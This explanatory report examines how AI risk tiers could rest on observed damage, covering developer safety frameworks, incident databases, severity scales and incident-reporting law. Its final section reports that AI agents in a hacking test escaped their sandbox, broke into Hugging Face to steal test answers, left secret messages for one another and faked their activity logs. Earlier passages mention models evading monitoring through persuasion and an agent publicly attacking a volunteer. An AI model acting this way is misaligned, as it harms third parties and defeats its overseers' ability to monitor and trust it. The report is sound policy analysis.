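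Neither version requires anyone to have suffered a loss. For cyberattacks, testers start with simple hacking exercises. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent of them in every category, with ten tries at each exercise, it stays at Moderate. Otherwise, it is provisionally rated High until harder tests are complete. A successful attack on a realistic corporate network that sets off none of the standard alarms would be one way to confirm that rating. So although the policy starts from catastrophic outcomes, in practice it rates models by how well they do on hacking tests. Meta's scenarios do give a reason for testing one ability and not another, which a list of capabilities alone would not.

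### Putting a number on acceptable risk

Meta calls its levels "risk thresholds", but they contain no probabilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that developers should first set true risk thresholds, which limit likelihood as well as severity, and then use them to set their capability thresholds.

Without a common limit, a company may accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for executives to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and have neglected how likely that harm is, which can make their thresholds stricter than the risk warrants.

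The US space industry used to apply a risk limit of 30 in a million to each of three rocket launch hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It now applies a single limit of 1 in 10,000 to all three together, which is close to the old combined total of 90 in a million. An AI developer could borrow that figure and decide that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. If 50 groups a year sought the model's help with such an attack and its safeguards failed to stop one in ten, five groups would get help. The model would then cross the capability threshold if it added more than 1 in 50,000 to each group's chance of success.

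Everything in this example except the launch limits is invented, but it shows how hard the method is to apply. If 500 groups sought help instead of 50, the permitted addition would shrink to 1 in 500,000. Even with 50 groups, experiments couldn't show whether a model stays within the limit, because it would take about 50,000 assisted attempts, on average, to produce one extra success. The developer would have to reason about which obstacles hold attackers back and whether the model removes them.

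Koessler and colleagues consider this difficulty the main argument against relying on risk thresholds. Past data is scarce, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to estimate the risk as low. There is also no agreed limit to copy from other industries, where the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

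Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. That seems right, because the answer in the example depends so heavily on a guess about the number of attackers. Observed damage would have a modest role in this approach. They want regulators and companies to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm, which would improve the risk estimates and, through them, the thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) took a step in this direction when it described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its assessments.

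### Waiting for the effect

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model Critical for AI self-improvement if it meets either of two conditions, one of which depends on effects that have already happened. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is that the model works as a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Testers could look for this ability before the model has sped up AI development. The second, a lagging indicator, is that the model has brought about a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that this pace has lasted for several months.

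OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per model generation, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The blogger thezvi calculates in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that if "several months" means three, the company would go through three generations before it met the condition, and probably at least four, since each new model could help build the next. Three generations would have taken more than a year at the 2024 pace. Thezvi calls waiting for the condition to be met "way too late".

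Thezvi also acknowledges that the lagging indicator is only a backstop. Either condition is enough, so the indicator can't delay a warning the tests have already triggered. It matters if the tests miss something. For example, a model might look unremarkable when tested alone but speed up research enormously when thousands of copies work together. A late warning would then still be useful if people can still act on it.

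The first column of Anthropic's table is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the row about AI systems that could commit sabotage includes both. To reach that threshold, a system must have some ability to act on its own and to deceive, and people must rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could be below the threshold as a homework helper and above it when it writes the training code for its own successor. In terms of the formula for expected damage, the threshold counts exposure as well as hazard. Anthropic can observe the usage directly, but the damage remains hypothetical, since it only has to be plausible that the system could carry out the sabotage.

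Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer to measuring an observed effect. One way to cross it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

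Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently. Together these act like a 9-fold increase in computing power:

3 × 3 = 9

A second normal year multiplies the total by 9 again:

9 × 9 = 81

Progress of this kind compounds, so doubling the normal rate of a 9-fold increase per year means an 81-fold increase. Doubling the 9 would give an 18-fold increase, which is only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

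In July 2026 Anthropic decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress at its usual rate, even if progress would have slowed without it. Suppose chips became scarce and progress would have fallen to 3-fold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the usual 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate, because two years at 3-fold also make 9. Anthropic doesn't count this case because such a trend might simply continue, and the company wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This is partly because observing a change is much easier than working out how much of it AI caused, a problem that also faces anyone trying to trace damage to an AI system.

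Meta considers progress to be accelerating substantially if models max out new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' release. This must happen for at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within an 18-month period. Anyone can check this from published scores, but the scores measure capability, so they provide little evidence of effects outside the laboratory.

Events in the world can also lead a developer to relax its safeguards. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm what the other company has done and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less when attackers can turn to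 another. Here too the trigger is a release, whether or not anyone has used the competitor's model to do harm.

### Which risks can wait for evidence of harm?

OpenAI's five criteria for giving a risk its own tiers, listed earlier, also determine which risks it leaves to observation. OpenAI based them partly on four similar criteria in Meta's 2025 policy and added a fifth, that tests can measure the capability.

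A risk must be "net new", so there will be few or no past cases to learn from, and safeguards may have to be in place before the first case occurs. For existing risks, OpenAI considers experience with released models an important source of information.

The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel its full effects at once or that nobody can feasibly prevent them after it has begun. A released pathogen could qualify. By the time investigators had traced an outbreak to an AI system, moving that system to a higher tier would not help the people already infected.

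The two criteria pick out the risks for which a damage threshold would work worst, because no damage has been observed yet and the first incident could be a disaster. Waiting for evidence of damage is more reasonable for harms that build up slowly and that people can repair, because a company can watch how people use its model, notice the harm while it is still small, and respond. Meta likewise leaves catastrophic harms that unfold gradually to its other safety processes, though it calls them serious.

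The criteria don't clearly classify every case. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes large-scale fraud, such as long confidence scams in which criminals befriend their victims before robbing them. These losses accumulate one victim at a time, and police and banks can count them as they occur. Meta could argue that the losses are "irremediable" because victims rarely get their money back, but the term would then cover many ordinary crimes.

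### Persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework had tiers for persuasion, and would have rated a model Critical if its content was "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. It said that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and that it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence campaigns. As a result, a score on a persuasion test can no longer raise a model's tier under the framework.

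There is a reasonable case for this, because most propaganda works slowly and leaves traces. A company that finds a network of fake accounts using its model can close them and publish what it found, and the public can correct some of the false beliefs the accounts spread. Investigators also learn from real campaigns which methods people use.

thezvi objects that this describes only the mild end of the risk. OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion fails, but thezvi infers that it must be "instantaneous or irremediable" and accepts the purpose of that rule: if people can deal with a harm after it starts, it may not need a place in the framework. Extreme persuasion is different, because the people who would have to stop it could be persuaded not to. A model that can convince almost anyone of almost anything could also convince them that it has no such ability. Thezvi doubts that any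 response at the level of society could cope with this, even with advance warning.

The objection is strong against leaving out the old Critical level but much weaker against leaving out everyday propaganda. A damage record helps only if the people keeping it can still recognize damage and are willing to act on it. Whether OpenAI's approach is safe therefore depends largely on how persuasive ability grows. If it grows gradually, investigators should see increasingly effective campaigns long before a model can persuade the investigators themselves. If it jumps from one model to the next, only a test before release would give warning, and the framework no longer has a tier that such a test could trigger.

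Persuasion has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, which lists "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers, beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI wrote that document to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company still leaves manipulation out of its Preparedness Framework.

### What an incident changes

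These policies do consider actual harm, mostly as evidence. Meta considers serious incidents and near misses when it looks for new catastrophic outcomes to add to its list. Before releasing a model, it also considers incidents reported for other relevant models. It promises to update its published report on a model if an event, such as involvement in a major incident, changes its earlier assessment. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected.

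In each case, staff have to decide what the incident means. A model could contribute to a death and stay in the same tier unless staff concluded that it was more capable than the tests had shown or that the threshold was in the wrong place. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes figures for deaths and economic losses, but they describe disasters to prevent, and no clause requires anyone to add up actual losses and compare the total with those figures.

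No tier at Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI is based on damage in the strict sense that harm itself moves a system into a higher tier. Their thresholds for AI research come closest, but the observed effect in those is faster progress. Rules that take effect after people are hurt or money is lost come mainly from legislation. The companies can still react strongly to an incident without such a rule, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach.

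## How would the damage done by an AI system be measured?

A regulator who wanted to base risk tiers on damage would have to start with public records of AI harm, which come mostly from news reports. For each case, the regulator would need to know what happened, how bad the harm was, and how much of it a particular AI system caused.

### Three public records

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other document, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, adequate evidence, and an AI system that helped cause harm or near harm. Ten articles about one event count as one incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database had reached Incident 1618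 by the end of July 2026, after growing by 148 in three months.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, keeps a larger and more automated record. It calls an event an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm, and a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and select 10 to 30 of them. In mid-September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. One recent entry was a warning from China's minister of state security about AI threats, so the total is not a count of harmful events.

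The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and rate their severity. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analyzed the tracker's data from June 10, 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors accounted for 567 of them, failures and limitations of AI systems for 314, and socioeconomic and environmental harms for 24. Around half of reported incidents now involve tools that generate images, voices or video, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

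The AI Incident Database and the OECD treat near misses differently. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, the AI Incident Database can count the event as an incident, because someone outside the system prevented the harm. Under the OECD's definitions, it would be a hazard. If an AI system's own safeguard stops the harm, the AI Incident Database usually doesn't count the event at all.

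Merging the records takes judgment too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, combined these two databases with a third, AIAAIC, and used a language model to decide which entries described the same event. The researchers told it to keep entries apart when in doubt, accepting some duplicates to avoid erasing incidents through false matches. Their count is therefore probably too high.

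### The MIT severity scale

MIT's scale builds on a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET breaks an AI harm into four components: an AI system, someone or something that suffers, an actual or potential harm, and a link between the system's behavior and that harm. The link is missing if, for example, a child randomly dials an expensive number on a phone that has an AI assistant. CSET also separates tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. Data on tangible harm are more consistent because people can observe it directly.

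The tracker rates each incident from 1 to 5 in 13 categories of harm. The research group MIT FutureTech has published criteria for the original ten categories, in a version it gave to experts for a survey about future risks. The criteria for three of these categories show how the levels work.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
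| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance, or a global loss of privacy |

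The scale in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Levels 2, 3 and 4 each cover a hundredfold range of losses, so the levels rank incidents but don't measure how much worse one is than another. Levels are also not equivalent across categories of harm. One death and a loss of $1 million both rate 3, but Mylius does not claim that they are equally bad.

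A rating also depends on what counts as one incident. In the earlier example of a million people defrauded of $200 each, a single theft would rate 1, while the whole campaign would rate 4. Editors of the AI Incident Database may record a coordinated campaign as one incident and may also record individual cases within it.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria to ten incidents to see which would trigger an international response. In one incident, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of others without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought that a single image might rate 2 or 3 and that millions together deserved a 4 or 5. But under the numerical criteria, the episode scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none, and the scale had no rule for combining categories.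 The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now has separate categories for psychological harm and child sexual exploitation, which should capture more of such an episode. It still rates incidents one at a time, and its web page notes that this misses harms that build up across many events.

A damage rating depends heavily on how the scale treats near misses. Security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where they obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million login tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm 2 to 3 and the potential harm 4 to 5. An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database did not separate the two. Harm counted as "severe" if a few people were gravely injured or killed, or almost were, so the scale is a poor measure of how much harm has occurred.

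### Do raters agree?

In April 2025, Mylius estimated from spot-checks that the tracker's language model rated about 20 percent of incidents one or two levels away from a human's rating. For financial losses, one level is a factor of 100. Disagreements were more common in categories without numbers, such as harm to democratic norms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the supporting study.

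Experts don't agree very closely, though. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on incident classifications with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.56 and 0.68 between people, and 0.69 and 0.81 between a language model and people, so automation doesn't seem to be the main source of disagreement. The Weather Service staff who split four to two over a collapsed house had the same trouble with a written description, even though they agreed on what had caused the damage.

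### Which system caused the harm?

Editors of the AI Incident Database use a "but-for" test. They consider an AI system "implicated" in a harm if, without the system, the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way, even if other causes mattered more. This test determines whether an event belongs in the database, but it doesn't divide the blame. For example, police in Florida reportedly arrested the wrong man after an allegedly false facial recognition match. The arrest is an AI incident regardless of how much blame belongs to the software and how much to the officers who acted on the match.

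To move a model into a higher tier, a regulator would also have to know that it was the model involved. News stories often name only a product, and a company can replace a product's model without renaming the product. Sometimes even the product is unknown. In one of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues examined, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. Neither the agent's operator nor the model behind it was known.

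*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that some uncertainty about their cause, extent and severity is unavoidable, so more careful editing can't remove all of it.

### What would have happened without AI?

The but-for test can also attribute too much damage to AI. Atherton's roundup includes a $13,000 extortion scam in which criminals reportedly used an AI-generated voice to pose as a man's daughter. The deception depended on AI, so if he paid, the test would attribute the whole loss to AI. But criminals made fake emergency calls long before they could clone voices. If a human actor would have had a one-in-four chance of fooling him, AI added three quarters of the expected loss, or $9,750, and the rating falls from 2 to 1.

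The answer also depends on what "without AI" means. If three companies sell equally good voice-cloning tools, each could claim that its own tool made no difference because the other two were available. A damage record would need a fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's capability tests, to rule out that excuse.

For harms that build up slowly, investigators may not be able to apply the test to individual cases. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Some of them would have shown the same signs without a chatbot, and a chatbot may have helped others. Investigators can't tell which group a person belongs to by reading that person's conversations. Researchers would have to compare large numbers of users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

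### Harm per use

A rising number of incidents may mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, or only that more people use them or that journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues separate these explanations, which amounts to treating the number of reports as a product:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

One paper tested its method on conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. This sixfold increase could have occurred with no change in harm per conversation if, for instance, use had tripled and each case had become twice as likely to be recorded.

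The records also vary greatly in how many cases they cover. The two from 2024 each described one person's suicide. The 12 from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users, covered large numbers of people. Three others described safety tests with no real user at risk. Recorded harm therefore grew sixfold from 2024 to 2025 if measured by records, and at least 5,000-fold if measured by cases.

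Estimating harm per use requires knowing how much people use AI systems for the purpose in question, but companies seldom publish this. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining partial sources, such as census data and surveys, and giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The OECD's site instead compares coverage of AI incidents with all AI news. Incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but their share of AI news has fallen. This comparison adjusts for growth in coverage of AI but not for growth in its use.

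Harm per use isn't always the right measure either. If harm per conversation halves while the number of conversations quadruples, the total harm doubles.

### Which harms get recorded?

The share of harms that people report varies greatly by country and kind of harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database as drawing almost entirely on English-language media, which favor surprising or controversial stories. The database includes only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media cover. One prolific contributor often submits many of the reports on an incident, so the number of reports isn't a good measure of public interest.

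A single editor's search can also change the record. After noticing stories about manipulated videos in Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton cautions against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The clusters suggest how many incidents a similar search might find elsewhere.

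News coverage is also biased. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the AI risks covered in the news vary by country and, within the United States, by the outlet's political leaning. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that the records overrepresent sudden, alarming events that lead to legal action. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report. None of the records contained a child's own account.

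These gaps would distort any ranking of AI systems by damage. Atherton's roundup has 18 incidents involving robots, vehicles and other physical systems, but only five in the group covering employment, pricing and profiling. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian does so in public, while a job applicant may never learn that software gave them a low score. Companies may also have reasons not to disclose an incident. Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records doesn't show that a sector or country has had no incidents.

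### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Binance, the thieves used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). Binance has reportedly replenished 98 percent of the affected assets (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026). If Binance used its own money, it moved the loss from customers to itself without reducing the total.

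The whole loss rates 4 on the MIT scale. How much of it an investigator attributes to AI depends on how they reason about the hijacked tool. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Investigator's reasoning | AI's share | Loss assigned to AI | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The theft would have failed without the AI tool | 100% | $6.34 billion | 4 |
| The three reported steps deserve equal blame | 33% | $2.11 billion | 4 |
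| The thieves had a 90% chance of succeeding some other way | 10% | $634 million | 4 |
| They had a 99% chance of succeeding some other way | 1% | $63 million | 3 |
| The AI tool made no difference | 0% | $0 | 1 |

The rating stays at 4 unless AI's share is below about 1.6 percent, which would put the assigned loss under $100 million. Investigators can therefore disagree widely about the share and still agree on the level. Broad levels lose this advantage when the amount is close to a boundary. With a threshold of $1 billion, the figure for property damage in California's reporting law, the result would depend on whether AI's share was above or below 16 percent.

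If the theft in the first row needed all three steps, each step caused the entire loss under the but-for test. A regulator who kept separate totals for AI tools, developer tools and hiring fraud would therefore count the same $6.34 billion three times.

Even an undisputed rating of 4 would reveal little about what the AI tool could do, because the loss depended on how much cryptocurrency the thieves could reach. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the exchange's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool may have been useful to the thieves more because of its access to Binance's systems than because of any unusual ability. If so, moving the underlying model into a higher tier everywhere would not address the problem, since the model could not have played the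 same part without that access.

### The PHP flaws

A week before the Binance theft, AI contributed to a much larger hazard that caused far less recorded damage. On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

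By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a vulnerability that has led to no harm is an "issue", not an incident. It becomes an incident when attackers use it or put a real target in credible danger, and a decoy is not a real target. Based on those reports, the flaws would not add to the incident count, though they fit the OECD's idea of a hazard.

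If a million website administrators each spent an hour on emergency precautions, at $50 an hour, the precautions themselves cost $50 million in working time, which would rate 3 as a financial loss. MIT's published criteria cover "direct" losses but don't make clear whether spending on prevention counts.

AI may also have reduced the harm. Without the audits, the flaws might have stayed hidden until criminals found them, with or without AI, and attacked before any fix existed. The lowest rating on the scale is "negligible", so it can't show harm that a system prevented. Who did the searching matters less for judging capability, because the models helped find critical flaws in software that most websites use, and attackers could use the same ability. In the formula for expected damage, the hazard and exposure were both very high, and the fixes reduced vulnerability before many attackers could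 exploit the flaws.

### What damage indicators for AI would need

The MIT scale grades losses but gives investigators no way to infer what an AI system can do from the losses it causes. Tornado surveyors use damage indicators for this kind of inference. A similar method for AI would need a list of standard targets, such as the office network of a mid-sized company. Degrees of damage to that network might run from one stolen account to control of every machine. For each degree, experts would estimate how capable the attacker must have been, with a lower bound for a network full of unrepaired flaws and an upper bound for a well-defended one.

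Investigators would also have to adjust for human help, which tornado surveyors don't have to do. An expert criminal who uses AI for one easy step can cause the same damage as an AI agent that carries out the whole attack. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need records of what the AI system did as well as evidence from the victim. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers can see when their models behave dangerously but often can't see the harm that follows, while the people who could assess the harm usually can't see what led to it.

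The estimates would need to be checked against something other than damage, just as researchers used radar to check tornado ratings. Unlike tornado researchers, AI investigators can rebuild a target and run the same model against it many times. Cases with too little evidence to rate would still need a label like EFU, the "unknown" rating for tornadoes.

For harms without a distinct event, Gomez and colleagues propose tracking how common the harm is among users and raising an alarm when it rises abnormally, much as financial firms monitor fraud losses. This would require continuous data and shared definitions, but companies currently publish occasional estimates of different things. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis, while Anthropic has estimated how often conversations could seriously weaken a person's control over their own life, so neither figure can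 serve as a baseline for the other company's models.

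## What damage must be reported by law, and what did the Hugging Face breach show?

Public records of AI harm contain only what victims, journalists and companies reveal. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents to the state. These laws are closer to a damage threshold than developers' own policies are, because most of the incidents that must be reported involve death, injury or very large losses. But an incident that crosses the threshold only obliges the developer to file a report, and doesn't change the model's tier or safeguards.

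### Which developers the state laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companies that train "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It requires the most of "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings, a think tank, estimates that there are about five to eight of them. They must publish a safety framework and, according to the bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers with less revenue must provide a shorter transparency report, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Both groups must report incidents.

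Revenue mostly shows which companies can afford the paperwork, and neither revenue nor computing power depends on anything a model has done. As with any compute threshold, a dangerous model trained with little computing power could fall outside the law. According to the Assembly's analysis, the state's Department of Technology may advise lawmakers to change the law's scope as the technology advances.

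New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also apply to developers based on computing power and revenue. Both take effect at the start of 2027 and use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The main difference from California's law is the reporting deadline. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois shorten the 15 days to 72 hours.

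### What counts as a critical safety incident

The state laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and list four kinds.

| Category | What happens | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" comes true | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
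| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The first three categories cover only incidents that cause damage. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a model that OpenAI rates Critical, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until someone was hurt. A loss of control would be reportable if it caused even one broken arm.

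A huge loss doesn't always count either. To qualify as a catastrophe, the harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The Binance theft cost more than six times the $1 billion figure, but it probably wouldn't qualify because, according to published accounts, the thieves hijacked an AI tool as one step in their own plan.

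Only the fourth category can give a warning before anyone is harmed, because it concerns how a model behaves, which a developer could observe inside its own laboratory. However, several conditions must hold at once.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, falls into this group by default. The developer can try to show that its model lacks the capabilities that would justify the label.

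The European Commission can also designate a model that used less computation. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include benchmark performance, model size and the number of registered users. A model counts as having a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. In the formula for expected damage, these criteria cover exposure as well as hazard, so a model can attract stricter duties partly because it is popular, even if it hasn't harmed anyone.

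The EU AI Act requires developers of these models to report "serious incidents" "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees them (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- A person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
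- A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- A breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- Serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to meet the definition, which has no dollar figure, so the threshold is lower than California's in most respects. The definition is also vaguer, and DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined, which has drawn complaints from industry.

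A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines for a first report. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category covers cyberattacks that involve the developer's model, which the Act's definition doesn't mention.

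### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that its security team had stopped the attack. The company did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release.

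OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had told them to do so, but only inside the test. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability, and had confined them to a test environment without internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, broke into its production database and took the answers.

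| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity, as it later acknowledges |
| June 26 to July 13 | Period that OpenAI later lets outside investigators examine |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, which it has already contained |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| July 28 | OpenAI reports that the models also used accounts on four other services |
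| August 10 | A California official tells lawmakers that the event was not reportable |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their findings |

The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found where the messages were, and 700 joined the attack.

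The known harm was small by comparison, and nobody was injured. Hugging Face had to contain the attack and reconstruct what had happened, and when KQED reported on it, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to customers or partners. Of the four accounts on other services, the agents used one to relay traffic and one to store data, and only read the contents of the remaining two. Even if the clean-up cost $10 million, which is a guess, that would be 1 percent of the sum in the state laws.

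OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it showed that abilities measured in tests carry over to real systems. So the breach was strong evidence about capability, although the known damage was small.

It is less clear when OpenAI could have known. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face had already shut the attack down by the time OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The investigators could look at only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. This uncertainty would matter for any legal deadline that runs from discovery, as California's 15-day deadline does.

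### Was the breach reportable in California?

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had compared the hack with each category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They also doubted that the law applied, but were less certain than Snow.

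The breach falls outside three of the categories because it didn't cause the harm they require. It fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control" well, but that category requires death or injury, and nobody died or was injured. The category for stolen or altered weights also requires an injury. Nothing suggests that losses came near the third category's $1 billion threshold.

The remaining category, deception, has three conditions, the first of which is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The models had tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but perhaps they had only used every available means to solve it, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The August findings remove much of that doubt, because an agent that fakes its activity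 log is hiding something from whoever reads it. Snow spoke 16 days before those findings came out.

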